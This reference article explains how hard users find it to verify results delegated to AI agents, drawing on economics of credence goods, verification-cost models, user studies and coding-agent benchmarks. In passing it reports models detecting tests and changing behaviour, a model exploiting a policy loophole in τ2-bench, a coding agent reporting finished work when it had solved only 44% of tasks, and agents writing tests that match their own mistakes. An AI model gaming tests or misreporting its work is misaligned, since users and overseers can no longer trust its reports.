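# Task outcomes users can and cannot verify after delegating work to AI agents

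## What it means to check a delegated result

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. A plain chatbot only gives an answer or advice. People delegate whole tasks to agents and get back results such as a working program, a booked trip, a research report, a set of reconciled accounts or a negotiated price. Users can judge the quality of some of these results much more easily than others. Trying out a small program may take a minute, but judging a long research report may mean redoing much of the reading, and a buyer may never learn the lowest price the seller would have accepted.

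In January 2025, OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, an early example of a consumer agent. It types, clicks and scrolls in a browser much as a person would, and users could have it order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls language models that produce content on request "copilots" and agents that act for a user "autopilots".

Delegation means giving an agent a goal and the authority to pursue it, then receiving the result. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating a job involves more than splitting it into sub-tasks. Whoever delegates also assigns responsibility and authority, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. Economists have long studied this relationship among people as the principal-agent problem, in which the party who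 does the work knows more about how it went than the party who ordered it, and may have other aims. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which models detected a test and adjusted their behaviour to it. Users have reason to check either way, because a wrong result looks the same whether the agent was incapable or was pursuing something else.

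The outcome is the result the user receives or the change the agent has made in the world, not the steps that led to it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test agents, gives the example of booking a flight. The agent's last message may be "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Ground truth is the correct answer, or the actual state of affairs, against which someone judges an outcome. For the flight, it is whatever the airline's reservation system holds. Verifying, or checking, an outcome means using evidence other than the agent's own word to find out whether it is what it should be. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, similarly requires evidence from outside the model's own narrative, so asking the model whether it believes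 it succeeded does not count. The ground truth for some tasks is less firm than a reservation. Anthropic points out that in research, experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and the source material keeps changing.

### Advice and finished results

A user who receives advice still has to act on it, which gives them a natural chance to check it first. If a chatbot recommends a flight, the traveller opens a booking site to buy it and sees the dates, the price, the baggage allowance and a dozen other flights along the way. Much of the checking happens in the course of buying. An agent with a stored payment card buys the flight itself, so the traveller first sees the flight after the purchase and doesn't see the alternatives.

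Zhu and Cai describe a range of delegated authority, from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes something in the world. An agent that stops at the payment page for approval lets the traveller check the flight it chose, but not the ones it passed over. When the agent acts directly, the value of a later check depends on whether the user can still undo the action. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which anyone can revise, with sending one, which they group with making a financial trade or deleting a database. A user who finds an error in a draft can fix it in a minute, but after sending the email can usually do little more than apologise.

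Advice and finished results can overlap. A research report resembles advice because it changes nothing until someone uses it. But it is also a finished result, because the user has delegated the searching, reading and selecting. The user can judge the report's conclusions without seeing what the agent left out.

### Four questions

"Is it right?" is too coarse a question, because the parts of a result differ in how hard they are to check. It helps to ask four things:

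1. **Was it done?** The reservation, file or payment exists, or it does not.
2. **Does it meet what was asked?** The result matches the instructions that the user actually gave.
3. **Is it correct beyond what was asked?** The result also satisfies the conditions the user never stated but would have insisted on, and the agent caused no unwanted side effects.
4. **Is it as good as what else could have been had?** This needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the agent, or the user, acted differently.

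The four-part division is original to this reference, though parts of it have precedents. According to Anthropic, Descript tests its video-editing agent on whether it avoids breaking things, does what the user asked, and does it well. Zhu and Cai call a system verifiable when outside evidence covers its success, its compliance with policy and its important side effects. Neither scheme treats comparison with results the user never saw as a separate check.

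The broader the goal, the more an instruction leaves out that the user would have insisted on. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, what conduct is off limits or when it should come back for consent. The user could tell from a balance of $1 million that the agent had met the instruction, but not whether it had cheated customers along the way.

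### One flight, checked four ways

A traveller asks an agent for a return flight from Manchester to Tokyo, leaving on 3 March and coming back on 14 March, in economy, on a changeable ticket, for at most £900. The agent reports that it has booked one.

The traveller can find out whether the booking exists by entering the reference on the airline's own site, which takes a minute and needs no expertise. This differs from reading the agent's message or a confirmation page that the agent passes on. WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, makes the same distinction. According to Anthropic, its graders check the site's underlying records to confirm that an order went through, and do not accept a confirmation page as proof.

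Comparing the flight with the request is nearly as easy. The booking shows the dates, airports, fare class and price, and the traveller knows what they requested. This check can catch a return on the wrong day or a ticket the traveller cannot change, but not a problem with anything they forgot to mention.

A traveller who asks an agent to book a flight may forget to check whether a transit country requires a visa from holders of their passport, whether the fare includes checked baggage, or whether a connection is too short to make. The agent may also have added travel insurance that the traveller didn't want. Each of these questions has a definite answer in a government's entry rules or the small print of the fare. The hard part is knowing which ones to look up, since they aren't listed in the request. A traveller who misses the visa rule may find out at the check-in desk, when fixing the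 problem is expensive.

A traveller who wants to know whether another flight would have been better has to compare the booked flight with those on sale at the moment of booking. Fares and availability change, so a cheaper flight found the next morning may not have been on sale, or not at that price, when the agent bought the ticket. Only a fresh search at the same moment, with the same conditions, allows a fair comparison. That search repeats most of the work the traveller delegated, and it covers only the alternatives it happens to find.

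A result can fail one of these checks and pass another. Anthropic reports that in τ2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 handled a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The attempt failed the test as written, but Anthropic judged that it gave the user a better solution than the expected one. The airline might well have considered it a failure.

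### Checkable, affordable, checked

People often confuse three claims about a result: that someone could check it, that checking it would be worth the time and money for this user, and that the user did check it. Suppose an agent books a flight and the user needs to know whether the route requires a transit visa. Governments publish their entry rules, so in principle anyone can check. A frequent traveller with an ordinary passport may find the answer in two minutes. A family travelling on three different nationalities may need a paid adviser, and if the ticket was cheap, they might sensibly take the risk instead. Even the frequent traveller may have read the word "booked" and closed the app without checking.

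The same confusion affects how people read test scores. Engineers who test a booking agent control the test environment and can inspect its database directly. A high score therefore shows that the agent often succeeds there and that the engineers could tell when it did. It doesn't show that a traveller could tell, because travellers can't inspect an airline's database and see only the page the airline displays. Zhu and Cai conclude from their review that agents' means of acting have expanded more convincingly than the verifiable evidence for their autonomy. They find that verification often remains incomplete or has been evaluated only in settings that researchers can reset. Their judgement concerns the representative systems they examined, and they don't claim to have measured a trend across the field.

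A check also covers only one outcome, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). A traveller who verifies Monday's booking learns a little about the agent's reliability, but not whether Thursday's booking is correct.

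### Search, experience and credence goods

Buyers of ordinary goods face a similar problem, and economists sort goods by when the buyer can learn their quality. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates a distinction from his 1970 paper, *Information and Consumer Behavior*. Buyers can determine search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before they buy. They can determine experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only after the purchase. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them.

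Repairs are a standard example of a credence good. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes customers who still worry, after the repair is done and the bill is paid, that they paid for work that was unnecessary or never done. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) notes that economists use the term in two ways. Some mean goods whose buyers do not know which quality they need, like patients who cannot choose their own treatment. Others mean goods whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase. The second meaning fits delegated results in general. The first also applies when an agent decides what needs doing and then does it, like a mechanic who both diagnoses a fault and repairs it.

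Delegated tasks can produce all three kinds of goods. A party invitation that an agent designs is a search good if the host sees the design before ordering prints. If an agent chooses and books a restaurant, the meal is an experience good, because the user finds out whether the food is good by eating it. A survey of the medical literature that an agent compiles for a patient is a credence good, because a patient who needs the survey is unlikely to notice if it omits a decisive trial.

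Nelson classified individual qualities, and one result usually has qualities of several kinds. On the flight to Tokyo, the dates are a search quality if the traveller sees them before paying, and the legroom is an experience quality. For nearly everyone, how the price compares with every other fare on sale at that minute is a credence quality. Delegation can also change a quality's class. A shopper in a store sees a dress before paying, so its style is a search quality. When an agent buys the dress, the shopper first sees it on delivery, so its style becomes an experience quality. If the shopper asks the agent to wait for approval before buying, style becomes a search quality again.

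The classes matter because buyers have different powers in each. Nelson argued that buyers' main control over experience qualities is the choice of whether to buy the brand again. That control works only if they can tell afterwards whether the purchase was good, so markets for credence goods rely on other supports, such as liability. Nelson also explained why praise is of little use to buyers who cannot test it. Once shoppers know that Pepto-Bismol is a stomach remedy, they learn nothing from the claim that it is the most soothing one, because its makers would have an incentive to say so even if it were the least soothing. A traveller is in much the same position when an agent reports that it found the cheapest flight. The agent may have no sale to make, but the traveller cannot test the claim without running the search again.

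### Verifiability as a property of the task

Nelson's classes depend on what the buyer knows, while Tomašev and colleagues treat verifiability as one of eleven characteristics of the delegated task, defined as the relative difficulty and cost of validating the outcome. They place formal verification of code and mathematical proofs at the high end, where automatic checks allow "trustless" delegation, in which the delegator need not trust whoever does the work. Open-ended research is at the low end and requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labour-intensive oversight.

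One framework for delegation separates verifiability from criticality (how much harm a failure would do), reversibility, and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference, as with a request for a compelling logo). The separation is useful because a task can be easy to check but hard to reverse. After a bank transfer, for example, a user can learn within seconds that the money went to the wrong person but may not be able to get it back. The framework also uses verifiability to limit what should be delegated. If a result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system should break the task into smaller pieces until each one can be checked.

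A single rating for each task is convenient because the person delegating can estimate it before handing over the work, but it hides the fact that some parts of a result are harder to check than others. The traveller can confirm in a minute that the Tokyo flight reservation exists, but would have to repeat the full search to know that the price was good. The same problem occurs at the high end of the scale. A formal proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what the user needed.

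How hard a result is to check also depends on who checks it. An accountant can judge a set of reconciled accounts more easily than a shop owner can. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing work until each piece matches the available verification capabilities, such as formal proofs or automated tests. But they mean the capabilities of the agents and people who take on the work, and the shop owner who asked for the accounts may have none of them.

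## What a check costs, and when people make one

The verification cost of a result is the time, skill, money and waiting a person needs to reach a reliable verdict on it. A shop owner who cannot judge a set of accounts can hire an accountant to review them, and a traveller who doubts a fare can run the search again. Checking can take anything from a tiny fraction of what the work took to more than the work itself.

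### Cheaper than the work, as costly, or dearer

Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour of trial and error. Checking a finished one takes a few minutes and no skill at solving. The checker confirms that each of the 27 rows, columns and 3×3 boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the grid matches the printed clues. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme case. Finding two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product alone is practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can multiply a proposed pair and compare the result with the product in a split second.

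A quick check can make an unreliable agent useful. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of puzzle one time in ten, and its attempts take no time or money. If a check takes a minute and is always right, the user will have a correct solution after ten minutes of checking on average. If each check takes an hour, the average is ten hours, and the user may be better off solving the puzzle by hand.

Checking an answer can take as much work as producing it. This is often true of adding two 900-digit numbers, an example from Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Someone who rechecks only 90 of the 900 columns does a tenth of the work but has about a one-in-ten chance of noticing a single wrong digit. Wei gives some data-processing programs as another example, because following another person's code can take as long as writing one's own.

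Checking work can also take longer than producing it. A writer can put a date or statistic into an essay in seconds, but a reader who doubts it has to find a source, so fact-checking every statement may take longer than writing the essay did. Checking a proposed diet mostly involves waiting. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but Wei points out that it would take years to learn whether the diet benefits a general population.

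His most optimistic example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build and which, he writes, any layperson can quickly verify. That holds for features the layperson tries, such as posting a photo, but clicking around won't show them whether the site leaks private messages.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

1. **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
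2. **Speed.** A verdict on one solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Scale.** Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. **Low noise.** The verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. **Continuous reward.** The checker can rank solutions and not only pass or fail them.

He wrote the list with AI developers in mind. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, requires checking a huge number of attempts. A user with one result doesn't need checks that scale. Ranking helps a user who wants to know whether a better result was possible, though it doesn't fully answer that question. One of his examples, the kind of problem Google's AlphaEvolve system works on, is fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible outer hexagon. Anyone can measure a proposed arrangement and see whether it beats the previous best, but the measurement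 doesn't show that no smaller one exists.

From these properties Wei derives what he calls verifier's law, which says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If he is right, agents will improve fastest at work users can check, and more slowly at work they can't check, where they most need the agent to be right. His evidence is that most benchmarks proposed so far are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so the well-known benchmarks include few tasks that could contradict the law.

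### Is checking easier in general?

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Sudoku, played on grids of any size, is one example. Most computer scientists believe that for some of these problems, finding a solution takes far longer than checking one. This is the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Many people believe that checking is generally easier than doing, and they often cite computer science as support. But the conjecture covers only problems that are quick to check by definition, so it gives no reason to expect that a delegated task will be one of them.

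Checking can also be harder than producing in simple cases. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever, since one line that prints "hello" will do. But no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it halts.

The example is less worrying for someone who delegates, though, because the proof concerns a method that must work on every program. The user has only one program to check and can reject it. If they asked for a program that halts, they can send back anything that doesn't plainly halt and ask for a version without loops.

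The producer can also supply evidence with the result. Suppose someone claims that a very large number is the product of exactly two primes. Such a number is easy to make by multiplying two primes, but a person who receives only the number has no known fast way to confirm the claim. If the producer includes the two primes, the recipient can confirm it in moments.

Refusing unclear results works less well when a wrong result looks clear. A program may seem certain to stop but run forever on a rare input. Its author could stay within techniques they understood, but a checker has to consider every input that might break it. Security is similarly hard to check, because a program is secure only if it has no holes.

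A flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it. If a specialist or a second agent reports that a program crashes when a customer's name is blank, the user can leave the name blank and see within a minute whether it crashes. The user can therefore pay others to search for flaws and check only the ones they report. A report of no flaws is harder to confirm, because showing that a program never fails may take a mathematical proof or a test of every possible input.

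When checking work seems easy, it is often because people tolerate missed errors. Reviewing a scientific paper takes far less time than writing one, partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch everything. If a single missed mistake ended a reviewer's career, reviews would take much longer and many people would decline to write them. The effort a check takes therefore depends on the detection rate the user needs, meaning the share of an agent's wrong outcomes that the check catches. A check that catches half the errors in a piece of work may take a few minutes, while one that catches nearly all of them may take longer than the work did.

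The computer-science comparison also applies only when someone has stated exactly what counts as success. A person looking for a flat to rent usually hasn't. If they could write a formula that scored any flat for price, light, noise and distance to work, a computer could rank every listing in seconds. Most of the difficulty is in working out what they want, which they may only learn by visiting a flat. The time an agent spends searching is a poor guide to how much time and effort that check will take.

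### Wage, delay and experience

Economists have tried to write down what a check costs. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which machines can do more and more tasks cheaply but people still have to confirm that the results are right. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) For any task, they set

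cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The wage stands for what the expert could earn by doing something else. The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether an outcome was good, which is milliseconds for a program error reported by a compiler and years for a venture capital investment. The paper counts the whole delay as a cost, even if the expert spends most of it on other things, because someone remains responsible for any undetected error throughout. Experience is the practical know-how that lets an expert judge a result before the outcome is known. An experienced investor may recognise from a business plan that a company will fail, which partly replaces waiting five years to find out.

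Experience affects the formula twice, because experienced reviewers check faster but also charge more. In an invented example with a four-hour feedback delay, a check costs £200 if the reviewer has an experience score of 1 and earns £50 an hour. A reviewer with a score of 2 has better judgement, and the check costs £160 if they earn £80 an hour but £300 if they earn £150. Catalini and colleagues use the term "verification cost disease" for the possibility that top experts' wages rise faster than their experience speeds up the check, so that the fewest people can afford the best checkers.

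People can afford to verify a task, in the model, when the cost is below a budget, which is the most anyone would pay for safety on that task. The authors set a second test for automation. Their cost to automate is the complexity of the task divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as computers and data grow. A task is cheap to automate once that cost drops below the human wage. The two tests together sort all work into four zones:

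| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

According to Catalini and colleagues, generative AI first caught on for uses where people could check the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. They worry most about the "Runaway Risk Zone", where a firm can profit from using agents even though nobody can afford to check whether the output is any good.

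The verification gap is the difference between what agents can produce and what people can afford to check. One measure of it, the "measurability gap", is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. This subtraction can understate the share of tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone, which are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Suppose that 70% of tasks are cheap to automate, that people can afford to verify 40%, and that 25% meet both conditions. The Runaway Risk Zone then holds 45% of tasks (70 − 25), but the gap is only 30 points. The subtraction also takes off the 15% of tasks (40 − 25) in the Human Artisan Zone, which are affordable to verify but not cheap to automate. If each zone held 20% of tasks, the gap would be zero, even though a fifth of tasks would still be cheap to automate and too expensive to verify.

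Catalini and colleagues predict that the gap will widen, because computing power grows and the hours in an expert's day do not. They point out that a manager who can judge one agent's output would run out of time judging a hundred agents at once, however well the manager understands the work. This seems plausible, but it comes from a theoretical model whose formula is not based on measured checking costs and includes experience, which has no natural unit.

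The model also simplifies checking. Its formula counts time only as feedback delay, which suits an investment better than an essay. The sources for an essay's claims already exist, so the user spends time reading rather than waiting, and the formula can cover that time only by counting it as delay. A task also either passes the affordability test or fails it, so the formula cannot represent a quick check that catches half the errors.

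The paper also defines human checking narrowly. Once a check becomes automatic, like a test that a program must pass, it counts as part of the machine's work. Only checking that machines cannot take over remains, so some of the scarcity the paper predicts follows from its definition.

### Checking an analysis takes the skill that produced it

A person can check a finished sudoku without knowing how to solve one because the rules fit in one sentence, but there is no such list of rules for checking an analysis. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent why sales fell in the spring and gets back a tidy report, with charts, that blames a new competitor. To check it, the owner would want to know whether the agent compared the spring with earlier springs, how it treated the week when the shop closed for repairs, and whether prices rose at about the same time. The report may not cover any of this, and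 someone who could not have done the analysis probably wouldn't think to ask. Checking the report therefore takes much of the skill that went into producing it.

Researchers who delegate to agents face the same difficulty. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes researchers directing agents in plain language to search the literature, write code, analyse data and draft the paper. The researcher still controls quality and is accountable for the work. The name comes from "vibe coding", where programmers describe what they want and accept the AI's code without reading it closely. Feng and Liu warn against bringing that habit into research, because a faulty prototype wastes an afternoon of its maker's time but a flawed research claim can mislead a whole field.

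The need for skill would be less of a problem if the supply of skilled people were secure. Feng and Liu note that researchers develop their intuition partly through the drudgery, such as reading hundreds of papers or chasing a bug at night, that they can now hand to agents. Catalini and colleagues express the same concern as an equation:

change in experience = δ × (education)^γ × (routine work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − d × experience

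Here δ is the rate at which people learn, d is the rate at which their experience fades, γ is the weight of theory against practice, and σ is how closely simulated practice resembles the real thing. Education and practice multiply each other, so study produces no experience without practice. With γ at one half, cutting practice to a quarter halves the rate of learning.

The Missing Junior Loop is a proposed effect in which firms give routine work to agents because it is cheaper, and junior staff then never do the work that would have taught them to check it. The evidence cited for this is that demand for entry-level workers has declined in occupations exposed to AI. That decline fits the argument, but it doesn't yet show that anyone has become worse at checking.

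People can judge many things they could not make. A meal is an experience good, so a diner who can't cook still knows when the soup is too salty. The shop owner can judge the analysis in a similar way, by acting on it and watching sales, which requires no statistical skill. But that takes months, and other things will have changed by then. In the formula's terms, someone without experience has to wait out a feedback delay that an expert could have shortened.

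### How much checking is worth the effort

A user who has the means to check an AI system's work still has to decide how thoroughly to do it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models that choice for an employee who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and accept the result, or delegate it and check. If the check finds an error, the employee redoes the task by hand. The paper includes default numbers that can be used to work through the reasoning.

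With those defaults, the worker succeeds 75% of the time when working by hand, and the AI system succeeds 65% of the time. A success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure costs 6, in arbitrary units. The AI's work is free. Doing the task by hand costs 5 × (1 − efficiency), so a worker with an efficiency of 0.5 spends 2.5. Checking takes an effort between 0 and 1 and costs exactly that much. The share of the AI's errors that the worker catches is

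detection rate = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × checking ability × effort)

Checking ability runs from 0 to 1. More effort always catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort catches fewer than the last.

Working by hand gives an expected value of 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5, which is 2.0. Delegating without a check gives 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6, which is 3.1. Delegating reduces the chance of success by ten percentage points. Success and failure differ by 14, so this lowers the expected value by 1.4, but the worker saves 2.5 by not doing the task. A worker who cares only about expected value will delegate.

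The worker then decides whether to check the AI's work. When the worker catches an error, redoing the task succeeds 75% of the time, which is worth 0.75 × 14 = 10.5, and costs 2.5, for a net gain of 8. Since the AI is wrong 35% of the time, a perfect check is worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 before subtracting the effort of checking. A check that catches only some errors is worth 2.8 times the detection rate, minus that effort.

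The first bit of effort raises the detection rate the most, by 2 × ability per unit of effort. It is worthwhile only if 2.8 × 2 × ability is greater than 1, so ability must be above about 0.18. A worker below that level delegates without checking, and the success rate falls from 75% to 65%.

Above that level, the worker adds effort until one more unit would bring in only as much as it costs. Solving for that point gives

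effort = (√(5.6 × ability) − 1) ÷ (2 × ability)

At an ability of 1, the worker's effort is about 0.68. The worker then catches about 58% of the AI's errors, and the success rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.58 × 0.75, or about 80%. The table adds an intermediate case and shows what the outcome is worth to the employer. By default, the employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30% of the worker's costs.

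| Way of working | Checking effort | Errors caught | Success rate | Value to worker | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | none | none | 75% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Delegates, ability below 0.18 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegates, ability 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| Delegates, ability 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 4.03 | 8.48 |

The worker with an ability of 0.3 checks at about half of full effort and still succeeds less often than by hand. With these numbers, the success rate gets back to 75% only at an ability of about 0.47. An employer therefore can't tell whether the work has got better or worse just from knowing that staff check the AI's output. Huang and colleagues also set the employer's minimum standard at 6.4. The worker meets it by hand but not after delegating with a weak check or none.

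In every row the worker is better off than when working by hand. A person who delegates their own task is both worker and employer, and in the model, access to AI never makes such a person worse off by their own judgment. They accept more failures in exchange for less work. Leaving a result unchecked can therefore be sensible, for example when an agent picks a film for the evening. Problems arise in the model when someone else, such as a patient or client, bears most of the harm from a failure.

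A better AI system can make the results worse. With the default numbers, a poor checker delegates if their efficiency is below 0.72 and otherwise works by hand. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the cut-off rises to 0.86. A poor checker with an efficiency of 0.8, who used to work by hand and succeed 75% of the time, now delegates, checks nothing and succeeds 70% of the time. Huang and colleagues also find that, across the whole range of workers, raising the AI's success rate by five points improves results for some and worsens them for others.

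Slower workers also have less reason to check, because a caught error means redoing the task, which takes them longer. In the model, checking becomes worthwhile at a checking ability of about 0.18 for a worker with an efficiency of 0.5, and about 0.26 for one with an efficiency of zero. The model treats efficiency and checking ability as separate traits, but if checking an analysis takes the same skill as producing it, the two will usually go together in that kind of work. The people most tempted to delegate an analysis would then also be the least able to check it.

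These results depend on some generous assumptions: the worker knows exactly how often the AI is right, a check never rejects a correct result, and there is only one task, so nobody learns or gets out of practice. In an extension where the worker overestimates how often the AI is right, for instance after a run of apparent successes, unchecked delegation spreads further. The default numbers were chosen to make the thresholds visible, and the exact values shouldn't be read as estimates for any real workplace.

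The abrupt switch between working by hand and delegating is a more robust result than the numbers, because it appears whenever the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated. If each further bit of delegation costs more than the last, the switch is less abrupt and some workers delegate part of the time.

### How often people check

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits in this way, they should check more when errors are likely or serious, and less when checking takes more effort. Testing this properly would require observing people as they use agents for real tasks with something at stake, but most of the recent evidence comes from what people say they do or would do.

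Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, ran an online study with 56 engineering and computer science students in Milan. Each student watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events in each. They then saw an answer attributed to an AI system. Some of these answers did come from an AI system, others were simply the correct answers, and one group also saw errors that the researchers had planted. After each video, participants rated their trust in the system and chose what they would do if they wanted a similar video summarised.

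Over the 392 trials, participants chose to use the AI and check its output independently in 58.7%, to reject its help in 29.1%, and to delegate fully in 12.2%. Even when they rated their trust at 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, they chose to keep some control in 79.3% of trials. Most of the full delegation came at a rating of 4, where participants delegated fully in 27 of 64 trials, compared with 18 of 153 at a rating of 3.

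These are intentions, and saying one would check takes no effort. The participants had also just watched the video and answered the question themselves, so they could compare the AI's answer with their own without further work. Someone who delegates a task to an agent usually has no answer of their own to compare. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that their checking option covers anything from glancing at one part of the video to working out the whole answer again.

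One of their findings is hard to explain by costs and benefits alone. The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% with each video, even after the researchers adjusted for trust. Yet the videos didn't get harder to check, and participants' trust showed no matching rise. Participants may have become tired or used to the system, but it isn't possible to tell which from the study. The 22% estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 45%.

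Surveys suggest that most users say they check at least sometimes. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria for *Alignment Debt*, asking about the extra work that poorly suited AI systems cause them. Among those who reported problems with unreliable, poorly evidenced or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others.

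The cost-benefit account predicts a difference in this direction, because a check is worth more when errors are frequent. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who check more will find more errors to report. There is less support for the cost side of the account. Many respondents struggled with slow connections or expensive mobile data, which make looking things up slower or more expensive, but these problems had little or no connection with whether people said they verified. The survey asked about verifying in general, so a person who checks one answer in twenty could truthfully say yes.

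Records of people at work are closer to how people really check. To show how their model could use such data, Huang and colleagues use a dataset in which 33 clinicians diagnosed 324 patient cases, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI system's predictions. They analyze one clinician and 38 cases, counting a case as a success only if the diagnosis matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone succeeded in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%. The clinician took about a third less time per case with the AI.

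Under the model, these numbers imply that the clinician spent most of that time checking and caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 correct cases, so the 9% estimate rests on a single extra correct case. The clinician was also taking part in an experiment and hadn't chosen to use the AI. The model also implies that the clinician would have done better working alone. The paper presents the calculation as an illustration, not as a test of the model.

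In earlier experiments, people relied more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate, and checked less when they were overloaded or short of time. A cost-benefit model can explain this, since hard tasks take more effort both to do by hand and to check. Fatigue or misplaced confidence can also explain it. The model shows that workers can look careless without making any error of judgement, but it cannot show that the people in those experiments made none.

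## Code, bookings and proofs: results that are cheap to check

A check that takes almost no effort is worth making even when the agent is usually right. Programs, bookings and mathematical proofs often allow one, because an outside system can do most of the checking without relying on the agent's account of its work. A developer can run a set of tests on a program and see within minutes which ones fail. An airline's database shows whether a reservation exists. A proof assistant is software that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

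An agent's own account of its work can be unreliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports results from 1,750 runs of coding agents on 50 tasks with four different models. One model submitted finished work in every run, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

### What a passing test shows

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the tester expects. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a program that takes 10% off orders over £100. One test checks that a £50 order stays at £50, and another checks that a £200 order comes to £180. A program that passes both may still wrongly discount an order of exactly £100, or crash when a customer returns an item and the total goes negative.

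More tests help, but they can't cover every input. Even a program that only adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years. So testers pick a few inputs, and anyone who relies on the result assumes that the program handles the others the same way. That assumption is usually reasonable for ordinary inputs to code written in an ordinary way.

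Testing is much weaker for checking security, because attackers look for inputs that nobody expected. A customer lookup page may do what the shop owner asked and return the right record for every name in the tests, yet show the entire customer list to someone who types a fragment of database code into the name box. A security reviewer would try that input, but testing for one attack doesn't show whether the page is safe from others.

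Tests are not independent evidence if the agent that wrote the code also wrote them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, so the tool usually produces the tests along with the code. If the agent misreads "over £100" as "£100 or more", it will probably write a test that expects a discount at exactly £100, and its program will pass. The user then has to check whether the tests match the request, which Wang and colleagues describe as moving the effort of checking without reducing it. They still value tests that people write deliberately to record a requirement once, so that they don't have to check it by hand repeatedly.

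Users can also read the code, but agents don't make this easy. Wang and colleagues find that agents' changes to a program are consistently longer than the fixes human developers wrote for the same problems. They also cite a 2026 Sonar survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing what agents produce.

Jarmak separates two ways in which a check can fail. The tests may be too weak to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour, or they may not have run properly on the version the user received. For example, if an agent changes the code after its tests pass, the results are for an earlier version. In large companies, the full set of tests can also be too slow to run on every change, so "the tests pass" may mean only that some of them ran and passed.

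### Would a maintainer accept it?

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). Fail-to-Pass tests, which fail on the old code, then check whether the patch fixes the problem. Pass-to-Pass tests, which pass on the old code and should still pass, check for some unwanted side effects.

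Open-source projects have a stricter check. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the code that everyone uses. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two checks. It paid four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 of its problems, using five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

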